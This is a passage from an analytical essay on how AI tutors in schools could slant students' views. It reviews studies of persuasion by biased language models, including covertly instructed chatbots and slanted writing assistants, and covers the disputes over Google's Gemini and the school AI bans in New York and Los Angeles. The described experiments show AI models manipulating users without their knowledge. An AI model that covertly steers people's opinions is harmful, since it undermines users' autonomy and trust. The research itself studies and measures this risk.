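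The reform also failed in several of its aims. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but their views moved slightly the other way, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. It also wanted to strengthen a national identity that included ethnic minorities, but the reform had no statistically significant effect on this. Students' political activity did not change significantly either, though undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote. The government also told teachers to hold more discussions and rely less on memorisation, but students noticed no clear difference.

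Cantoni and colleagues cite research by Fouka, which found that attempts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century had the opposite of their intended effect.

### Schooling under the Nazis

Schools in Nazi Germany taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects of this teaching in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions, including whether Jews had too much influence in the world.

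About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this test, compared with 3.6% of people born in other decades. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 5.8 percentage points. The youngest of the 1930s group were only six when the regime fell. These people had had half a century to encounter contrary evidence, so their answers are a better sign of closed minds than anything in the Chinese survey.

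The cause is harder to establish in Germany than in China. Every German child went through Nazi schooling, so Voigtländer and Voth could only compare people born in different decades, and children of the 1930s also lived through the war and the defeat. They argue that schooling and the Hitler Youth mattered most, because the effect was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members. This is evidence against broadcasting as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the classroom or the youth movement mattered more, since both reached everyone.

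The teaching had more effect where people were already prejudiced. The researchers measured older prejudice by the votes that anti-Semitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912. Where those parties had won no votes or fielded no candidates, people born in the 1930s were still about four percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. The gap was about four points wider for every ten percentage points of the vote that the parties had won. A former Hitler Youth member quoted in the paper thought that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition.

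An overly agreeable tutor could reproduce this pattern on a small scale. Whoever controls the tutor would probably find it harder to create a new prejudice.

### Evolution in American schools

Schools can also change minds by teaching established science. In the 2000s, some American states expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their standards for science courses. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, Arold (2022) compared neighbouring year groups on either side of these reforms. Arold explains that the timing depended on institutional details such as election dates and how long board members served, so states are unlikely to have reformed their standards just as their teenagers were already changing their minds.

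Fuller coverage of evolution increased students' knowledge of it at the end of school. As adults, these students were more likely to accept evolution and to work in the life sciences. The effect on belief was largest among adults who were Black or had grown up in urban communities, according to GlobeNewswire's *Fewer scientists more skepticism of science in states that limit evolution instruction* (2022), a press release about the study.

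A change in students' beliefs after a lesson is not evidence of capture. A school that teaches evolution to children whose families reject it is changing minds, and most biologists would say it is doing its job.

The effects were also narrow. Arold found no change in students' religiosity or political attitudes, and the Chinese textbook raised trust in officials but not in banks. If AI tutors have similar effects, a slanted account of the Seattle strike would be more likely to change a student's opinion of strikes than her overall politics.

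### One reading of an AI-written history

Shu and colleagues gave 1,912 American adults short accounts of the Seattle strike and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read accounts from Wikipedia. Others read accounts by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, written either with no political instructions or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. The facts were accurate in every version. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

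People who read the default AI accounts averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here that is 0.1 divided by roughly 0.7, or 0.14.

With a d of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the AI accounts would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice of text made no difference. This assumes that opinions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The difference between two random readers' opinions has a standard deviation 1.41 (the square root of two) times that of one reader's opinion, so we divide 0.14 by 1.41 and get 0.1. About 54% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.1 standard deviations above its middle.

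The deliberately liberal accounts had a d of 0.28, or about 58% by the same calculation. The conservative accounts had a d of −0.13, so their readers were the more conservative of the pair about 54% of the time. The model's latent bias had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal slant.

The results are less clear when readers are grouped by their politics. The liberal accounts moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative accounts had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default accounts had no significant effect within any group, so the evidence for their effect comes only from the whole sample. The experiment also used Wikipedia as its baseline, so it shows that the accounts and Wikipedia had different effects, but not which was fairer.

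Other studies have tested AI that people use to look things up. Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Some of the pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in one direction and 0.27 in the other. They had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and the summaries that stressed benefits had no significant effect on either.

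The summaries that stressed benefits were more persuasive to people who knew little about the issue or had more trust in AI. This pattern was less consistent for the summaries that stressed harms. Students, too, often know little about the subject they are studying.

Chatting with a slanted model can also change decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city budget between four services, and then to discuss it with a version of GPT-3.5. Some unknowingly got a version with a liberal or conservative slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Participants who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. The study was small and the model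 is now very old, but the result suggests that disagreeing with a chatbot's politics does not protect people from its influence.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Many students use AI to help them write. A paper in *Science Advances* tested whether this changes what people think. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Most had not noticed the bias or its influence on them.

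The assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so the effect did not come only from reading one side's arguments. The assistant may have had more influence because people who accept a suggestion have, in a sense, written the argument themselves.

The researchers also warned some participants that the assistant was biased, either before or after they used it. The warnings did not reduce the effect, which is discouraging for schools that hope to deal with slant by telling students to be careful.

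### When warnings work

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

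Warnings of political bias can have a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. In the strongest warning, participants read that the model's training data was skewed against their own party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more.

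Warnings may have failed with the writing assistant because it finished sentences and, unlike a chatbot making an argument, gave warned readers nothing to dispute. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

A warning can also lead people to keep a mistaken belief. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and defended views that most academic economists share, such as that a government's budget does not work like a household's. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician could use the same tactic to get students to ignore an honest tutor, just by persuading them that the tutor belonged to the other party.

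AI can also make a slanted text more neutral. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 news summaries written by the AI features of three web browsers. About 31% of the articles with an ideological lean received a more neutral summary, while only 2.6% of neutral articles received a slanted one. An AI tutor that summarised a partisan textbook might likewise remove some of its lean.

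However, the browsers toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that were hostile to them. The researchers think this may reflect differences in how journalists express praise and criticism. They used a language model to judge the slant and did not test what readers believed afterwards, so their results do not contradict the experiments on persuasion. The study also examined ordinary products summarising other people's writing, whereas most of the persuasion experiments used models instructed to take a side.

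### Do small effects add up?

A student might use the same tutor for ten years, so it matters whether many small influences accumulate or fade. The most relevant AI experiment lasted eight weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

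By the end, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers then had another group, whose chatbot had not argued with them, hold a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The table shows the main results on one scale. The last column gives the chance, calculated as before, that a randomly chosen person who had the exposure leans further in its direction than a randomly chosen person who did not. The studies used different questions and different groups of people, so only large differences between rows are informative.

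| Exposure | Length | When measured | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of leaning further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New politics textbook in China (Cantoni and colleagues) | Three years | About one to four years after leaving school | 0.10 to 0.20 | 53–56% |
| Default AI history instead of Wikipedia (Shu and colleagues) | Two short texts | Immediately | 0.14 | 54% |
| AI summary in search results (Xu and colleagues) | One session | Immediately | 0.25 to 0.27 | 57–58% |
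| Chatbot that argued covertly (Velez and colleagues) | Eight weeks | At the end | 0.03 | 51% |
| Chatbot that argued openly (Velez and colleagues) | One conversation | Immediately | 0.36 | 60% |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added site features that steered people towards economic topics. Four in ten people never saw the subject mentioned. When it was mentioned, the relevant sentences came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

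But lack of exposure was not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the arguments heard more than twice as many of them as people whose conversations had offered few, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over time. Both results count against the idea that repeated small exposures steadily add up to a larger effect.

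A side experiment measured how quickly persuasion fades. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% of the original.

If a tutor gave a lesson of this strength every three weeks, and 60% of the accumulated effect survived each gap, the total would level off at about 0.42 standard deviations (0.168 divided by 0.4). Once the lessons stopped, it would fall below 0.06 within twelve weeks. If each lesson's effect instead stopped fading after three weeks, leaving a permanent shift of 0.1, ten lessons would move students by a full standard deviation, which is a very large change. The long-run danger therefore depends much more on how much of the effect is permanent than on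 how strongly one lesson persuades.

The Chinese evidence fits neither version well. Three years of lessons moved students' views by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as reading a single AI text, so the effects of separate lessons do not simply add up. Yet the shift was still there after students had left school, so the effect did not fade completely. However, both the old and the new textbooks were official, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the government's message and could miss a larger effect of hearing the government's message at all.

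There are other reasons to expect slant to have little lasting effect. Children also learn from parents, friends, teachers and the internet, and most remember little of what they learned in history. The German and Chinese results both suggest that lessons have less effect when they conflict with something students already believe or want. People may also notice a slant. Those with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than others rated theirs, and were less keen to keep using it.

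However, a shift that is trivial for one person can matter across a country. If people were evenly divided on a question, moving everyone 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction would split them about 56 to 44. The biases of thousands of teachers partly cancel out because they lean in different directions, but a single tutor used by every school would push all its students the same way. The students would not notice, since their classmates' views would have shifted too.

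### From adults to schoolchildren

Nearly all the AI experiments tested adults, who may respond differently from children. Voigtländer and Voth describe childhood and early adulthood as the time when people are most open to outside influence. Children also know less about most subjects and are used to learning from whatever their school gives them. But bored teenagers may be less attentive to a tutor than paid participants are to a survey.

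One small trial did involve school students, though it tested facts, not opinions. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 high-school students answer eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, which they had already covered in class. A robot argued for the right answer to six of the questions and the wrong answer to two. It swayed three quarters of the students, who did better than expected when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They followed it less often when it sounded uncertain.

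Students who had used language models more were even more likely to follow the robot, particularly on the two easiest questions it got wrong. With only 40 students, this could be a chance result. The questions were also about circuits, where it makes sense to defer to a machine that seems reliable. Students might be less willing to follow a robot's opinion on a political subject such as strikes.

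School would also remove some of the obstacles the covert chatbot faced. That chatbot had an opening only when somebody mentioned the economy, but a history course brings every student to the Seattle strike on a set date. An adult who finds a chatbot preachy can stop using it, while a student usually has to finish the lesson and may have to repeat its account of the strike in an exam. In this respect, the open conversation is a better guide to a history lesson than the eight weeks of passing remarks, although a teacher could more easily catch a tutor that argued as openly as that chatbot did. A tutor used only for algebra would have almost as few openings as the covert chatbot.

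## What do companies gain from the classroom, and can schools refuse them?

In August 2026 many American students gained access to a chatbot at school because a company had changed a default setting, not because their teachers had asked for it. Companies gain users and data this way, and may later gain sales. Schools can refuse a separate chatbot fairly easily, but they find it much harder to refuse AI that a supplier has built into software they already rely on. In November, for example, Google announced that schools that blocked its AI would also lose its search engine.

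### How the products arrive

Google opened its chatbot, Gemini, to teenagers' school accounts in June 2024. District administrators could decide whether to enable it, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). Google told schools in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* that features like Gemini were off for teenage students until an administrator turned them on.

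On 10 August 2026 Google began automatically switching Gemini on for students of every age in Google Classroom, the software teachers use to set and collect work. About 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. According to *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, Google had previously enabled Gemini there automatically only for students aged 18 and over, and it announced the change in a single line of a product bulletin. Derek Moore, the chief technology officer of Palo Alto's school district, said of Google's AI changes, "It feels like we're the last to know." Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Google defended the change by saying it had given notice in June and that schools could switch the chatbot off. But a district that was too busy to change the setting still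 got Gemini.

In November Google added an AI tutor called Guided Learning, which asks students step-by-step questions instead of giving the answer. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, Google released it in Classroom worldwide to schools that had already enabled Gemini, and planned to test it in Search at selected American schools later that month.

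Other companies have started with teachers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 and said it would be free for verified American school teachers until June 2027. Anthropic followed in July 2026 with Claude for Teachers, which gives teachers free access to its premium service. These products mostly help teachers prepare lessons. ClassCloud, in a newsletter for schools, warns that teachers sign up for free accounts one at a time and that these accounts "never cross a district desk". A district may therefore never vet the free products its teachers use, even if it carefully vets everything it buys.

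The companies also pay for training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced an academy that would train 400,000 teachers to use AI over the next five years, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about $58 a teacher, which is little for a company to pay if even a few of those teachers later persuade their districts to buy its products.

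### What the companies stand to gain

A child who has used Gemini since the age of eight may go on using it as an adult. Parents suing Google allege in their complaint that it sees young people as "another market to corner", according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). They also say that 80% of American classrooms use Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops. That figure shows how widely Google can reach future customers through schools, but not how many keep using its products because they used them at school.

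Companies can also charge for a product once schools are used to it. When OpenAI's free period ends, some teachers will have planned lessons with ChatGPT for more than a year and a half, and their districts will have to pay, move them to something else or persuade OpenAI to extend the offer. The risk is that a district pays mainly to avoid the trouble of changing, though free trials are ordinary business and the product may be worth the price.

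Companies can gain student data, as Google's own documentation shows. In November, Google began introducing a setting that saves what signed-in students do in Search and related services. The saved history can include their searches, information from the sites they visit, the AI's answers, and any images, files or recordings they provide. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives the example of a student whose past science questions help Search give more relevant explanations. This could help the student, but it could also make a rival product seem worse because it lacks her history.

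Google says that it doesn't use this history to train generative AI models. Administrators can switch off personalised recommendations for students under 18, but that doesn't stop Google saving the history. Students can turn the history off themselves, but administrators can stop Google keeping students' search history only by turning off Search. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* criticises the new setting because students or schools must opt out of it. Google does not expect to introduce these settings in the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area until 2027.

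Companies that sell advertising or subscriptions also have a reason to keep people using a product longer. Google said in a statement that it designs its school tools to support learning and not to "maximize screen time or engagement". Critics worry most about chatbots that act as a student's friend, because a lonely teenager could talk to one for hours. New York City has banned these from its schools, and the AFT wants suppliers to promise not to provide them. The danger is plausible, but these precautions are not evidence that any company has built a school tutor to keep students using it longer than their work requires.

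Advertising would give a company the clearest reason to slant a tutor's answers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Senator Markey's office (2026), in a letter to OpenAI, called this a "potentially dangerous" transformation of online advertising, which had until then mostly appeared beside search results or in social media feeds. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a related concern in a letter about Google's plan to build Gemini into its shopping services (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google's New AI Shopping Partnerships*, 2026). Both letters were about products for the general public, not schools.

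Children have more protection. Under American federal law, an online service generally needs a parent's consent to collect personal data from a child under 13. Since a 2025 amendment, it also needs separate consent to share that data with other companies for targeted advertising. California bars suppliers of school software from using students' data to target advertisements at them, and other states have passed similar laws. OpenAI said it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18. Google says it does not use data from its core school services for advertising. Search is not a core service, but Google says in its privacy notice for schools that it does not use school students' personal information to target advertisements there either.

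These rules mainly limit how a company uses a child's data to choose advertisements. They would do less to stop a tutor from recommending its owner's products to every student, for instance by suggesting the company's writing software whenever someone asks how to organise an essay. A label disclosing this slant might not help much, since noticing the slant did not protect people in Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, though that slant was political rather than commercial.

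Companies can also influence what students learn about AI itself. Google's *5 new ways we’re helping students and young people learn and grow* promotes its own programmes on using AI and spotting AI-generated content. In August 2026 a social studies class in Plymouth, Ohio, practised writing good prompts for Gemini. New York plans to give high-school students two 45-minute lessons on AI that include its bias and risks, but one of the AI programmes it is trying out in high schools comes from Intel, which sells computer chips. Students can learn useful things from a company's lesson, but the company has little reason to devote much time to whether they would be better off without its product. Most teachers are new to the subject and may not notice what is missing.

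### Google Search and the all-or-nothing choice

On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it would reverse its default again. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, wrote that school students' accounts would have no access to Gemini or Google Search until an administrator turned them on. The company expects to make the change in early 2027. But a school that does not accept the AI tools cannot have Search either (ABC News, *Google will cut off search access for students*, 2026).

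Schools that refuse will keep Google Classroom, Docs and Drive. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026), an educator's guide to the policy, says schools that accept will reportedly be able to choose between two versions of Search. One has AI summaries and open-ended chat, and the other replaces the chat with Guided Learning. If a school refuses, students who try to search will see "a message from their school" that Search isn't available, Phillips told The New York Times. Some of them will presumably blame the school.

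Google argues that schools asked for control and that the new default gives it to them. It also says it cannot take AI out of Search because, in Phillips's words, the two are "deeply integrated". Some education nonprofits that campaign for responsible use of technology accept much of this. According to Rubin, in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*, they think Google finally gave districts the off switch they had asked for but explained it badly. The change does meet one complaint from August, when James O'Hagan, who oversees technology for a Wisconsin district, said the default should be "requiring permission, not automatic adoption".

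Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey wrote to Google's chief executive on 9 November that the policy put schools in an "impossible position" because they had to either give students technology that might harm them or lose an essential research tool. EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) reports that Markey asked whether Google would let schools turn off the AI and keep Search, and requested its research on the safety of the AI features. A photograph in Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents protesting across the street from Google's Chicago office on 11 November.

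Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, thought that Google was retaliating. The two largest districts had restricted AI in September, and she called the timing of the announcement "not coincidental" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). An education technology critic also saw a business motive, to get more people using AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). Both are inferring the motive from the timing and the company's interests. Google had already been moving Search towards AI for everyone, and it redesigned the search box around AI in May, months before either district acted (Ruwitch, 2026). Ross argues that the policy pressures schools to accept AI whatever Google intended, and this seems right.

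The technical dispute is partly about what "integrated" means. Google may well use AI throughout Search to interpret questions and rank web pages, and that AI might be very hard to remove. But the schools are objecting to the summaries that AI writes above the list of links, and several districts have already found ways to hide those. Fairfax County in Virginia built a browser plug-in that removes the summaries from students' results. A school district in Niles, Michigan, published a similar tool that anyone can install for free. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, announced the day after Google's policy that its filter could block both the summaries and AI Mode, Google's chat version of Search.

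So students can use Google's ordinary results without seeing the AI's answers. A small district in Michigan can hide those answers, so Google could presumably offer the same option, although the workarounds do not show that it could remove AI from the rest of Search. The workarounds are also fragile. According to the instructions for the Niles tool, Google often changes its search page, and each change may require a repair. It is unclear whether schools that use such tools will be able to keep Search once the new policy takes effect.

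The New York Times reported on 18 November that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines. Search is probably one of the easier Google products to replace, since students can open a different website. Replacing Classroom and a district's Chromebooks would mean moving years of assignments, retraining teachers and buying new laptops. This is called lock-in: leaving a supplier is so expensive and disruptive that a school stays even when dissatisfied. Google has not made Classroom conditional on accepting AI, but a district that depends on Classroom has less power to bargain over everything else. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of Los Angeles schools, got applause at a public meeting for saying that the district was not bound to Google's products.

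Markey had given Google until 30 November to answer. ABC News's report of 1 December does not mention a reply. That day, parents from eight states filed a class action in Marshall, Texas, asking for an order to remove Gemini from Google's education products, not for money. Google said that it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in the same week 39 Democrats in Washington called on federal regulators to investigate Google.

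In a letter to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, wrote that Google appeared to be using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" other companies that sell AI tutors. If they are right, Guided Learning could become the country's standard tutor even if it is no better than its rivals. An important difference from capture is that Google announced the policy openly, and critics have been able to fight it. But schools can contest Google's terms effectively only if they can realistically leave.

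### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City banned student-facing generative AI from preschool to eighth grade for one school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's total. Teachers may still use approved AI to plan lessons, and exceptions are available for students with disabilities, students learning English and those on career courses such as computer science.

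Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five trials of AI products, always supervised by a trained teacher. Students can use Quill, which helps with reading and using evidence, for no more than 15 minutes a week, and a mathematics coach called Edia for no more than 20. A group that includes students, parents, teachers and union representatives will assess the ban and the trials and recommend policy for later years. The head of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, serves on a panel advising the city.

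Los Angeles went further on the same day, barring all of its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year. According to K-12 Dive, students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course and reading the district's rules. A committee will send recommendations to the school board by the end of the school year.

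Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human connection, and need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Campaigners in both cities said companies had not yet shown that the technology was safe or improved learning. Some also objected to the companies' power. Lila Byock, founder of the Los Angeles group Schools Beyond Screens, said the bans showed that people could reclaim public schools "from corporate influence".

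Both cities have lifted AI bans before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so a month later, but by the following summer New York's chancellor had promised to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2026 New York proposed leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers, then dropped the plan after a backlash. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects much more organised opposition than before if the cities try to lift the current bans. In New York, a coalition of parents, teachers and students still wants a complete two-year moratorium.

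The bans show that large districts can refuse an AI tutor if parents push hard enough. The federal Department of Education warned schools in August not to confuse education technology with consumer technology, but it said that limits on devices were a local decision. Smaller districts have the same legal freedom but less influence over suppliers. Google might change a product to keep New York as a customer, but it probably wouldn't for a district with four schools.

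### Can a school ban AI that is built into ordinary software?

A ban on all generative AI would be very hard to enforce. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee of Stanford University says the technology is entering so many products that it is "hard to disentangle". Canva and PowerPoint use it to suggest pictures and layouts for students' presentations. Some tools that translate, read text aloud or predict the next word of an email also use it. Teachers may not know that an update has added generative AI to a familiar program.

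The Los Angeles school district ran into this problem with Google's search summaries. It first told students not to interact with them, but students cannot easily ignore the answer to a homework question once they have seen it. The district had turned off AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, and in November it blocked the summaries too. Blocking them was practical, but the district needed two months and special software to enforce its own rule on one supplier.

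Lee thinks districts that say they are banning generative AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems for students. A ban on those is workable on school devices. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and families at Georgetown University, also believes districts can turn off the most troublesome student-facing features, but would rather let individual schools or communities decide than have a huge district impose one rule on everyone. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is in everything, and hopes bans will push companies to remove the worst features.

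Students can also use AI on their phones or at home, where a school's rules do not reach, so a ban may do little to stop them having a chatbot write their homework. But it does stop the school from requiring them to use one, and it keeps a supplier from making its tutor part of lessons before anyone has studied the effects. Preventing those two things matters more for the risk of capture than blocking minor AI features such as PowerPoint's picture suggestions.

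### The companies' evidence and their promises

Companies argue that well-designed tutors help students learn, and they have some good evidence. Google DeepMind tested the Guided Learning tutor with Sierra Leone's education ministry and the organisation Fab AI, in an eight-week randomised trial of 1,763 students in 12 schools. According to Rojas, students who used the tutor gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than those who did not. By the same calculation as for the persuasion experiments, a randomly chosen student who had used the tutor would outscore a randomly chosen student who had not about 57% of the time.

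Google describes the gain of 0.258 standard deviations as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students where the trial took place usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a school system where students normally learn faster. Students who were already strong in mathematics benefited most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. Google helped to run the trial and has an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the benefit difficult to dismiss.

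A good result for Guided Learning does not show that Google's other products are safe for children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 2,600 test searches on accounts set up for children with the strictest safety settings. Its assessment, *Google Search*, found that the AI in Search completed all 180 homework assignments testers gave it, missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and gave instructions for making deepfakes. Google disputes the assessment, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026).

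These tests document failures that could seriously hurt a child, but they don't measure how often real students encounter them. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, asked Google in October to explain its research on the risks. The evidence is much weaker for the harms that would follow most directly from the commercial motives, such as a company slanting a tutor towards its own products or profiting unfairly from what it knows about a child. Critics have good reason to fear these harms, but so far they mostly infer them from what companies would gain.

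Microsoft has responded to the backlash with promises that schools can enforce. In September it agreed to ten privacy and safety standards, written by the AFT, that a district can add to its contract. They bar Microsoft from training AI models on student or teacher data and from providing chatbots designed to make users emotionally attached to them. Microsoft must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages. On 2 December it added a guide for parents on how its AI works in schools and what teachers can control. Anthropic has also adopted the AFT's standards.

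About two dozen districts have shown interest in adding the standards to their contracts, according to Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools. Clancy called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that does not deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. That seems too harsh, because a contract that a district can enforce in court gives it more protection than a page on a company's website. The arrangement is awkward, though, because Microsoft and Anthropic also help pay for the AFT's training academy. The union may bargain as hard with its funders as with anyone else, but parents cannot easily check whether it does.

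The main terms Keierleber describes cover data, emotional attachment and what happens when a company breaks its promises. They do not stop a company from changing how its tutor explains a strike or an election, or require it to tell the school when it does.

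## What do governments want from AI in schools?

Governments mostly want AI in schools to raise scores, reduce teachers' paperwork, and provide lessons for children who live far from a good school. Some also want control over political content. China's government has stated that aim in writing. In the United States, President Donald Trump has used federal funding and publicity to promote a patriotic account of the country's history, while Republican-led and Democratic-led states write their own requirements. El Salvador and Estonia have brought in AI from American companies and have announced little about who can change what it tells students.

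In November 2025, Microsoft said that over 200,000 teachers and students in the United Arab Emirates would get its AI tools and learn to use them. The same month, a financial company in Kazakhstan announced that 165,000 educators there would get a version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, as Singer (2026) reported in The New York Times. A government that signs a deal like this shares control of lessons with its supplier.

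### China's plan for political education

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which five government bodies issued in April, covers AI at every stage of education. Many of its aims would be unremarkable in any country. The ministry wants AI to help teachers prepare lessons and mark homework, bring better teaching to rural schools and the poorer central and western regions, and assist students with disabilities. It also wants to prevent cheating, leaks of private information and excessive competition over exams.

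The plan also has political aims. "Ideological and political education" is compulsory in Chinese schools, and the textbook that Cantoni and colleagues studied was part of it. Under the plan, developers will build large models specifically for this subject, and schools will offer an "immersive" form of it that is "available at all times". The state will organise national collections of training text, with political education listed as the first priority. It will also develop its own education models and strengthen their "value alignment", which here presumably means agreement with official values. A security review is supposed to ensure that the models' output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good".

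The plan also includes a digital record for each student, and software that writes exams and assesses moral development as well as academic work. Together, these measures would let the state influence five of the seven layers described earlier: training data, post-training, filters, student profiles and tests.

Student records may matter as much as the models. The plan does not say that the political tutor will store students' questions, but a student in Chengdu who suspects it might has a good reason not to ask why factory workers in Shenzhen went on strike. The best argument for an AI tutor over a textbook is that students can ask it questions, and that argument is much weaker if they are afraid to.

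Some of the ordinary aims also have a political side. The ministry wants AI to promote standard Chinese in rural and western schools, which could help children find work in other provinces. In Tibet and Xinjiang, it would also extend a policy that has already pushed local languages out of many classrooms. The ministry also plans to share its education models with other countries, and whatever slant Chinese developers had trained into the models could then influence students there.

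China has also been cautious about children's use of AI. In May 2025 a Ministry of Education committee issued the *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools*. Under the guide, primary pupils should not use open-ended AI on their own. Middle-school students may examine the logic of what it writes, and high-school students may explore more freely. Local authorities should keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools can use. Teachers must not let AI replace their teaching or answer students' questions directly. For young children, these rules are similar to New York's ban.

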